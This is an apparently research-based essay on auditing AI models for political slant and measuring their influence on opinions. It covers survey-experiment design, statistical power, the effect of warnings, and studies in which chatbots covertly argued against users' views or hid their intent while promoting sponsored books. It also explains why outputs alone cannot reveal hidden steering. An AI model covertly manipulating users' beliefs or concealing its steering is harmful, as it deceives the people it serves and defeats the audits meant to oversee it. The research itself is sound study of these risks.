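Even if an audit uses real accounts, an operator could notice the same unusual questions arriving from many of them within a few days. With memory on, the audit's questions could also enter a user's history and affect later answers. An auditor could instead ask volunteers to donate conversations they have already had, which no system could have recognised as a test. These conversations would be harder to compare, because everyone will have asked something different. Donors may also withhold their most revealing conversations.

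### Where a slant comes from

An audit can detect a slant without showing what caused it. The assistant's training, the operator's hidden instructions, the documents the assistant retrieves, and steering applied while it writes could all produce the same slant. Camargo gives a short proof that outputs alone can't always identify the cause.

The proof covers a single step of writing. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability, *P*, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A steering layer can change these to any other set of probabilities, *Q*, that is zero wherever *P* is zero, by multiplying each token's probability by *Q*/*P*. Since *P* × *Q*/*P* = *Q*, the system then picks tokens with exactly the probabilities *Q*. A second model trained to have the probabilities *Q* does the same without steering.

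Suppose a model would complete "The rule will mainly..." with "protect" 60% of the time and "burden" 40% of the time. Steering that multiplies the first probability by 2/3 and the second by 3/2 changes them to 40% and 60%. Another model might have learned the same probabilities in training. If the two systems' probabilities match at every step, each possible answer is equally likely from either system, so no number of questions will tell them apart. Camargo extends this conclusion to hidden instructions and retrieved documents by analogy, without a separate proof.

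Something similar seems to have happened in practice. Polityka reports that on 3 September 2024 the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to questions about election predictions and polls changed suddenly and in similar ways. The researchers suspected that the companies had quietly adjusted their safeguards for the election season, but could not confirm it. CITP found that before the 2026 election, 78% of answers to voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did, and the recommendations became more common. CITP can't show that one change caused the other, or tell whether the system was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions.

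Auditors can still trace a slant to anything they can switch on and off. CITP can attribute the 0.10 SD movement to ChatGPT's memory setting because the researchers changed that setting and kept the questions the same. To trace a slant to anything else, auditors would need more than the answers, such as the model's word probabilities, a reference copy of the model to compare with the product, or a signed record of which steering rules were running. Camargo notes that even a verified record would not show that the rules were fair. The source of a slant matters to anyone who has to decide who is responsible and what to fix, but auditors can measure influence on users without knowing it.

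### Slant is not effect

Checking answers for slant may miss some that change people's minds and flag others that don't. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether automatic manipulation detectors can predict which conversations change beliefs. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

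The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change, ranging from −0.05 to 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. With 1,035 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09, so it would probably have detected a strong link. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that counts of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict influence.

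Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still find manipulative language, as intended. The study also measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. But the result means an auditor can't use a detector's score to estimate how much an assistant changes minds, just as a slant rating can't show how much a slanted summary changes its readers' opinions.

Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46 across four models, although even the best predictions missed by about 14 points on average. Part of that correlation may come from the starting ratings, which the models also saw, rather than from the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up.

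## Running a survey experiment on framing

If an audit shows that an assistant's answers about the lending rule dwell on its cost to lenders, a survey experiment can test whether those answers change people's opinions. Most framing experiments have tested frames written to be strong. The slant in an assistant's ordinary answers is likely to be milder, so a study can easily miss its effect, or overestimate the effect if it finds one.

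### Writing the texts

A good design for the lending rule has four groups. One reads a baseline text, such as an encyclopedia entry about the rule. Another reads the assistant's default answer. The other two read slanted answers that the researcher instructs the same model to write, one with the burden frame and one with the safeguard frame. The slanted answers test whether the experiment can detect framing effects on this subject. If neither changes opinions, a null result for the default answer is weak evidence that the assistant has no influence. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used this design with summaries of historical events.

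The texts should match in length, reading level, layout and accuracy. Otherwise, readers may respond to those differences instead of the framing. Matching the content is harder, because emphasis frames usually draw on different facts. If every text contains the same ten facts and varies only their order, the space each one gets and the words around them, any difference in opinion between the groups comes from emphasis. If each text keeps its own selection of facts, the difference combines the effects of emphasis and new information. People who use an assistant get both, so texts with their own selections give a better estimate of the assistant's total influence. Texts with identical facts help explain how that influence arises.

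Each arm needs several answers from the assistant, because its replies vary and some will sway readers more than others. Suppose a single answer's effect typically lies 0.10 SD above or below the assistant's average effect. If everyone in the arm reads the same answer, the estimate carries that error no matter how many people take part. If each reader gets one of 20 answers at random, the error falls to about 0.02 SD (0.10 / √20) with the same number of respondents.

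### Hiding the purpose and choosing the question

People who suspect that a study is about AI bias may read more warily, or give the answer they think the researchers want. Psychologists call these changes demand effects. To limit them, researchers describe the study truthfully but broadly, for example as a study of how people read summaries, and mix the question they care about with unrelated ones.

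Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) took several such precautions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early study of whether a biased writing assistant changes its users' opinions on a public issue. They presented the experiment as a writing task, in which participants replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They didn't put their central question directly after the writing. They also didn't ask for participants' overall opinion beforehand, because people who have just stated a position may feel committed to it.

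The main question should ask about something the text doesn't directly state. If an answer stresses that income checks delay loans, and the survey then asks whether the rule would delay loans, a difference between the arms may show only that people remember what they read. Asking whether they support the rule, or would want a similar one for credit cards, is more informative. But effects can be smaller on questions further removed from the text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, an AI summary stressing harms, or, for the control group, no summary. The table gives the effects relative to the control group, in SD.

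| Outcome | Benefit-framed summary | Harm-framed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic itself | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for related public policy | 0.04 | −0.23 |

The benefit-framed summary had almost no effect on policy support, while the harm-framed summary retained most of its effect. The difference between their effects on policy support was not significant (*p* = 0.097), so it may be due to chance. Even so, a researcher who had tested only the benefit frame and asked only about policy would have reported a null result. Asking one question close to the summary's content and one further from it guards against this, if the researcher chooses the main question in advance.

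### Fixing the sample size and the analysis

The number of people a study needs depends on the effect size the researcher expects, and older framing research is a poor guide to that. Amsalem and Zoizner found medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions across their 138 experiments, and negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect usually means about 0.5 SD, although researchers use the label loosely. A researcher expecting 0.5 SD would recruit about 63 people per arm. But Shu and colleagues estimated the effect of an AI model's default summaries at 0.14 SD, and a study with 63 people per arm would detect an effect of that size only about 12% of the time.

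A researcher also cannot safely assume that an effect size found on one issue will hold for another. *Framing social policy preferences* reviews experiments on subjects such as pensions and welfare. About 30% of the studies found clear effects, 9% found none, and most had mixed results.

A researcher can gain power without recruiting more people by asking for opinions beforehand and then comparing people who started from similar positions. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at *r*, the study needs only (1 − *r*²) times as many people. With *r* = 0.7, that is 51%, so a study that needed 800 people per arm would need about 410. The earlier question can reveal the study's purpose to participants, so it is safest to ask it in a separate survey some weeks before.

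Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a plan, called a preregistration, that specifies the baseline, the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and any subgroups to compare.

Four arms make six possible pairs, and testing that many raises the chance of a false alarm, even if the tests were planned. Shu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *p*-values of *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*. That result and all those with smaller *p*-values count as significant. With six tests, all six are significant if every *p*-value is below 0.05, but if only one is below 0.05, it must be below about 0.008 to count.

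The analysis keeps all participants in the arms to which they were randomly assigned. Dropping people who skimmed the text could make the arms no longer comparable, because a slanted text might itself cause some people to skim. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this problem by checking attention before the writing task and excluding the 8% who failed.

Afterwards the researcher debriefs participants by telling them what the study was about and what was slanted. This may not undo the effect. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* that telling people about an assistant's bias after they had used it did not reduce its influence. A debrief on the lending rule should therefore also supply the facts that the slanted answer left out.

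### AI summaries of a strike and a student protest

Shu and colleagues recruited 1,912 people, sampled to match the US population on several traits. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 campaign by student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

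The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give the model a set of political opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

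| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (points) | Effect size (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia are statistically significant. The default summary, written without any request for a political slant, had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, but that description depends on the two averages falling on either side of 3.5. A change of a tenth of a point is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step on the scale.

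Detecting an effect of 0.14 SD with 80% power takes about 800 people per arm, by the rule of thumb for sample size (15.7 / 0.14²). If the study's four arms were equal in size, each had about 478 people. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then √(2/478), or 0.065 SD, so a true effect of 0.14 SD is 2.16 standard errors from zero. Significance requires 1.96, so the study had about a 58% chance of finding the effect.

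Significant results from studies with low power tend to overstate the effect. With a standard error of 0.065, no estimate below about 0.127 SD can reach significance. If the true effect is 0.14, the significant estimates average about 0.18, because the significance test removes the low ones. If the true effect is only 0.07, about one study in five reaches significance, and the estimates from those studies average 0.16, more than twice the true effect. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because the overstatement comes from the significance threshold and not from researchers' choices. Someone repeating the experiment should plan for an effect of perhaps half the published size, which would take about 3,200 people per arm to detect.

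The default summaries also had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The overall effect is roughly an average of the three, so the groups may have been too small for the study to detect it in each one. If each group made up a third of the sample, each arm had only about 160 people per group, and a true effect of 0.14 SD would have reached significance only about 24% of the time.

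Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects. They found moderate support for no effect in each of the three groups. But a summary that affected none of the groups could not have affected the whole sample, so either the overall result is a false positive or the effects within the groups were too small for these tests to detect. The data are not enough to tell which, although Bayesian tests often favour "no effect" when the real effect is small compared with the range the analyst allows for.

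Other results make it more likely that the effect is real. The two events gave similar results when analysed separately. GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal-framed summaries of many similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the default effect than for its size.

### Biased autocomplete

People also encounter AI text when an email program or word processor offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such suggestions change opinions by having 1,506 US adults write posts about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the others used a GPT-3 assistant configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, the favourable assistant had shifted opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, each toward the view it argued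 for.

An assistant that supplies arguments might change minds simply because the arguments are good. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this explanation in the first of two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key. The third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the key question among questions on unrelated topics.

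People who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so part of its influence comes from writing alongside the suggestions. An experiment that shows people finished texts may therefore understate a writing tool's effect. However, the two groups may not have taken in the same arguments, because people can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence.

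About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people were not randomly assigned to accept or reject suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none are probably not representative of everyone who had the tool.

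In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. The treated group's attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. The assistants had instructions to take a side, so the experiments show how far an operator could shift opinion, not how far an ordinary writing tool does. The researchers measured only short-term change. Testing whether a shift lasts requires a longer study, such as an eight-week field experiment.

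### Why warnings failed in one experiment and worked in another

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a different result. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed the belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to persuade them while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, one arm saw a blank screen, and another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this. A third read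 that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A fourth saw the same text, facts about the political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The partisan warning without the material on Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

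The difference between the experiments is most likely due to the wording of the warning. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people to be careful because the AI was biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares their warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Their warning is closer to the general warning, which failed in both experiments, than to one saying that the machine favours the other party.

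The kind of influence also differed. ChatGPT argued openly against something the person believed, and people who had read the strongest warning wrote longer replies and disputed more. An autocomplete tool only offers to finish a person's sentence, so the person has no one to argue with.

Low power may account for the rest. The second autocomplete experiment needed at least four groups: people without AI, people with AI, people warned and people debriefed. That leaves an average of at most 274 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.24 SD. If the answers had an SD of 1.2 points, that difference is 0.29 points, more than half of the shift the researchers were trying to reduce. Adjusting for the opinions they had measured earlier would have lowered the detectable difference to about 40% of the shift, if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. The experiment could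 therefore have missed a warning's effect if it cut the influence by 28%.

The two experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest. A specific, partisan warning can weaken an AI's open persuasion, though even the strongest warning left 72% of the persuasive effect intact. Nobody has shown that a general disclaimer protects people from covert influence.

### Asking people whether they noticed

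The evidence suggests that asking users whether an assistant seems biased, though easy, is a poor way to detect covert influence. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced, only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view thought the suggestions were imbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. In the later experiments, roughly three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them, although the comparison between groups showed that it had.

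*Reactive Writers* suggests one reason. In that study, which did not set out to prove cause and effect, people accepted only ideas they agreed with, so the text felt like their own. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented, and someone can agree with every idea they accept and still end up with a one-sided set.

Because of the gap between 10% and 30%, an operator who relied on complaints would hear mostly from people who dislike the assistant's position. People also see bias in balanced texts that they disagree with, so a researcher would need to know how many people call a balanced assistant biased to interpret the 30%. Jakesch and colleagues did not test a balanced assistant.

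A chatbot's reputation also affects survey answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave ChatGPT the same instructions in every arm, yet people who had read a partisan warning were more likely to report afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Even without a warning, Republicans reported such a bias more often than Democrats.

People can't reliably report their earlier opinions either. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before it began. Those answers also differed between the groups, by 0.14 SD, which suggests that some people believed they had already held their new opinion before the study. So a question like "Did the assistant change your mind?" can't replace a comparison group or a record of earlier opinions.

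Noticing a slant may not protect people from it. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, gave US participants biased answers about two candidates in an Australian election. When the researchers used simple masking to hide the bias, preferences still shifted a great deal, while awareness of the bias fell close to zero. They also cite earlier work on biased search results in which the few people who noticed the bias shifted further toward it. However, participants had to know little about Australian politics, and the unmasked answers said outright which candidate was better, so the shifts don't show how an ordinary assistant affects voters with settled views.

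Self-report works better for open persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the strongest warning rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, and it did persuade them less. With covert influence, people have no such argument to rate. An auditor can use reports of bias to decide where to look, but a lack of reports is not evidence that an assistant has no influence.

### Guessed purposes, prior exposure and missing rival frames

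If participants guess the study's purpose, a gap between the arms may suggest influence that isn't there. Researchers usually check for this by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about. About 14% of Jakesch and colleagues' participants said it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and most thought it was about attitudes to social media or the use of writing assistants. This check misses people who guessed but didn't say so.

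A stronger test is to tell some participants, chosen at random, that the researchers expect the text to lower support for the rule, and tell others that the researchers expect it to raise support. If the two groups answer almost alike, participants' guesses about the study's purpose can't explain much of the effect. If the hints change answers by as much as the texts did, the result can't be used as evidence of influence.

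Prior exposure has the opposite effect and hides real influence. Suppose 40% of the sample have already asked an assistant about the lending rule, and its framing has had its full effect on them. They are in every arm, and reading the text does not change their opinions. A true effect of 0.14 SD then shows up as 0.084 SD, which takes about 2,200 people per arm to detect. The more widely people use an assistant, the harder it is to find a control group that it has not already influenced.

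A researcher can ask at the start how often people use assistants and whether they have asked one about the rule, then check whether the effect is larger among those who haven't. The comparison is imperfect because heavy and light users differ in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison faced a similar problem because Republicans had probably heard more claims about "woke AI" before the study. The warnings had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats, as expected if Republicans had already absorbed the message, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.40).

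Xu and colleagues found that benefit-framed summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, although harm-framed summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes. Choosing an obscure or very recent subject reduces the problem of prior exposure. Few of Shu and colleagues' participants are likely to have discussed a 1919 strike with ChatGPT, though many may have discussed strikes in general.

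Experiments that leave out rival frames tend to overestimate framing effects. Most framing experiments show people a single frame in a quiet setting. Outside the experiment, someone who reads an AI's answer about compliance costs may also see a news report about families in debt. Research on competing frames, including Chong and Druckman's 2007 work, tests what happens when people see both. Amsalem and Zoizner found that the more realistic experiments with competing frames produced only small effects.

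Framing may have even less effect during a live campaign. In a study summarised in *Framing Effects*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested frames during a Swiss referendum on immigration. Whichever side the frames favoured, they strengthened the positions voters already held as supporters of a party.

To test for this on the lending rule, the researcher adds an arm that reads the assistant's answer and then a text with the opposing frame. If the effect disappears, the assistant probably has little influence on people who follow the debate. The extra arm needs as many people as the others, or more if the researcher expects competition to shrink the effect without removing it. For a subject that the news rarely covers, the assistant's answer may be the only account a person reads, and the ordinary single-frame experiment is then more realistic.

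## Measuring effects over weeks of ordinary use

Most survey experiments record opinions within minutes of a single text or conversation. In ordinary use, people may go weeks before raising a subject, and they may encounter the same slant many times. Researchers have to follow people for longer to learn whether effects last or add up under these conditions.

### How fast open persuasion fades

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from studies of chatbots that argue openly for one side. Hause Lin's team had voters talk with such chatbots before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Conversations of about six minutes moved US participants nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to ten points, and that a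 third of the US effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found a similar rate of fading in Britain. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 10.5. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

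*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. On UK policy issues, the AI's effect was 4.1 to 8.2 points larger than the humans' effect, depending on the human group. The researchers questioned the participants again in September 2026.

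| Persuader and outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| GPT-4o on UK political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI on UK policy issues | Median 10 months | 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | Median 10 months | 5% (from 7.3 points to 0.4) |
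| AI on donations to a charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and about three in ten of the people who had discussed policy did not return. Still, a shift of 1.9 points after ten months (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) is hard to explain as a demand effect, because few people would remember for that long what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

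### An eight-week field experiment

All these conversations were open arguments that the researchers had arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something much closer to covert influence in ordinary use. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that stealthily argued against the user's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

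Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for a single overt conversation. Kalla translates these effects into shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes/no question about the policy.

The overt arm makes the small stealth result much easier to interpret because it shows that opinion on this policy could move and that the survey questions could detect the change. Deliberately slanted texts serve the same purpose in a survey experiment. Kalla also measured movement relative to each person's starting view, so shifts in opposite directions did not cancel out.

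The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had probably had less time to fade than the stealth effect. If 40% of the overt effect remained a month later, as in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 SD, which is four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion. This is a strong argument about open persuasion, since an experimenter can pay people to spend 14 minutes debating a policy, whereas a user at home can change the subject or close the window. The experiment provides weaker evidence about latent bias, because the unmodified chatbot was the baseline and any slant it already had was present in every arm. The study also covered only one economic policy and one custom-built chatbot. That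 chatbot argued a case, whereas an assistant that influences users only through framing may never state one.

### What an estimate of 0.034 SD can rule out

If the three arms were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of the difference between two arms was 0.044 SD. The smallest detectable effect was therefore about 0.12 SD. Asking for opinions beforehand makes smaller effects detectable. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the standard error falls by 40% to 0.026 SD, and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.07 SD.

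The stealth estimate is about half of even the smaller figure. In the better case, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. The data would then be consistent with no effect or with one more than twice the estimate, but not with one as large as the 0.14 SD that Shu and colleagues found after people read one default AI summary of a historical event.

"Little effect" is therefore a fair description, but "no effect" would claim too much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD, an experiment would need about 13,600 people per arm, or about 4,900 if it adjusted for their earlier answers. A provider comparing versions of an assistant across its own users could easily include that many people, but few academic teams could.

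### How often the subject comes up

An average over a whole arm includes people who never mentioned the policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps that political scientists call "receive" and "accept". A person first has to encounter the argument and then has to be moved by it. If the argument has no effect on people who never encounter it, then:

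average effect = share of people who encounter it × average effect on those people

An average effect of 0.034 SD could mean that everyone encountered the arguments and hardly changed their views, or that one person in five encountered them and shifted by 0.17 SD, a respectable effect for a survey experiment. In the first case, an assistant's slant on the lending rule would matter little even during a national debate about online loans. In the second, its influence would grow as more people asked about the rule.

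In ordinary use, people will probably encounter any one policy only rarely. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to go on consuming relatively little political news even as AI use spreads. But people bring some decisions to a chatbot directly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had participants choose an e-book from a real catalogue. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, far more than when the books were simply placed in front of them. Only 17.9% noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 9.5% did when it concealed its intent. However, exposure was guaranteed because every participant had come to choose a book, and people tend to hold their views on economic policy more firmly than their preferences among unfamiliar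 e-books.

The amount of information probably matters too. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it wrote freely and about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The limit reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. An assistant that slips an argument into an answer about household budgeting has room for one or two claims.

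DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a partisan warning could cut a chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, so concealment should help a persuader. But an advantage of that size can't make up for reaching only a fraction of the audience or making a tenth as many claims.

A researcher can separate the two steps by logging when each participant first raises the subject, then comparing people in the slanted arm who raised it with people in the unmodified arm who also did. If the two chatbots behave identically until the subject comes up, random assignment makes these groups alike. Comparing people within the slanted arm who did and didn't raise it would be misleading, because those who ask about economic policy differ from those who don't.

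Limiting the comparison to people who raised the subject can also greatly increase its statistical power. Suppose one person in five raises the subject and those people move by 0.17 SD. With 1,053 people per arm and earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with later ones, a test on everyone would detect the effect about 26% of the time. A test on the roughly 210 people per arm who raised the subject would detect it about 83% of the time. Logging of who raises the subject has to be automatic, start on the first day and include indirect mentions, such as a question about why a loan application was slow.

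### Keeping the arms comparable for weeks

A longer study of the lending rule could follow Kalla's outline. The researcher surveys people about the rule among several unrelated policies, waits a week or two, and then randomly assigns them to an ordinary assistant or to the same assistant with a hidden instruction to use the burden frame whenever lending comes up. Because the assistant frames the rule instead of arguing about it, the result bears more directly on covert influence. Another survey, some weeks after the slanted assistant is switched back to normal, shows how much of any shift lasts. Some participants should answer only the first and last surveys, since repeated questions about a lending rule may get people thinking about it.

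The main danger is people dropping out. If the slanted assistant annoys strong supporters of the rule and more of them leave, average support among the rest will fall even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers often check for this with Lee bounds. They remove the surplus people from the arm that kept more, once from the top of the range of answers and once from the bottom. The two results show how far the drop-outs could have distorted the effect. In two of their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that drop-out rates differed between conditions, but the AI's advantage remained positive at both bounds.

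Small effects seldom pass this check. If 90% of one arm and 89% of the other finish the study, the researcher removes about 1.1% of the arm with more finishers. When answers follow a bell curve, cutting that share from one end moves the arm's average by about 0.03 SD, which is almost as large as the stealth effect. A study looking for an effect this small therefore needs nearly equal drop-out in both arms.

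Participants may also use other assistants during the study. If someone asks a different chatbot half of their questions about loans, the assigned one has half as many chances to influence them. The measured effect then understates the slanted assistant's effect on people who rely on it alone, though it may be a good estimate for people who switch between several.

### Whether small nudges add up

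An assistant with a slight slant can influence the same person every week. Whether these effects add up depends on how much of each one remains when the next occurs.

Suppose an assistant shifts a person by *e* each week, and a fraction *r* of the influence built up so far survives from one week to the next. The total is *e* after one week, *e* + *re* after two, and *e* + *re* + *r*²*e* after three. After *n* weeks it is:

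total = *e* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

As the weeks pass, *r*ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches a ceiling of *e* / (1 − *r*). If a person's opinion is nudged by 0.01 SD a week and 90% of the accumulated shift survives each week, the total can never exceed 0.10 SD, however long the person uses the assistant.

The same formula gives the ceiling implied by an eight-week total. The table takes the stealth estimate of 0.034 SD at face value.

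| Fraction surviving each week (*r*) | Weekly nudge (*e*) | Ceiling | Weeks to reach 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.017 SD | 0.034 SD | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 SD | 0.041 SD | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 SD | 0.060 SD | 22 |
| 0.96 | 0.005 SD | 0.122 SD | 57 |

If half of the influence disappears each week, the eight-week experiment was long enough to measure almost all of it. If 90% remains each week, the most it could reach is nearly twice what the experiment measured, though that is still only about 3 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question.

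The studies of open persuasion give a rough idea of *r*. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 a week. At that rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. In fact 14% remained, which on its own implies an *r* of about 0.96 a week. Influence evidently fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so no single value of *r* describes it.

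If a small part of each nudge never fades, the total effect has no upper limit. Suppose 15% of each nudge is permanent and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% after a month. A total of 0.034 SD after eight weeks would then become about 0.09 SD after a year and keep growing by about 0.06 SD a year. This is a pessimistic case, because it assumes that subtle nudges last as well as a 14-minute argument and that the hundredth nudge works as well as the first. People are unlikely to be moved as much by hearing again that income checks slow down loans, and they also hear opposing arguments elsewhere.

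The uncertainty in the estimate matters at least as much. If the true eight-week effect were 0.085 SD, near the top of the interval in the better case, the ceiling at *r* = 0.9 would be about 0.15 SD.

Adding a survey halfway through would not settle the question. The effect after four weeks would be 0.032 SD with *r* = 0.5 and 0.021 SD with *r* = 0.9, a difference far too small for a study of this size to detect. A more practical test would randomly assign people to one, three or six persuasive conversations over several weeks, so that the influence is strong enough to measure, and survey everyone months later. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects. Until researchers do this, the claim that small nudges add up to large effects rests mostly on the formula.

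Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world, since there is no evidence of it there. This is a reasonable reply to predictions of mass persuasion. But hardly anyone has had the means to observe covert influence of the size in the table, so the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence against it.

### Slanted edits that pass between people

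Influence can also build up as it spreads between people. If an AI tool slants a post while editing it, the post can carry that slant to readers who never used the tool, and their own posts may pass some of it on. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this with an audit and a simulation in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*.

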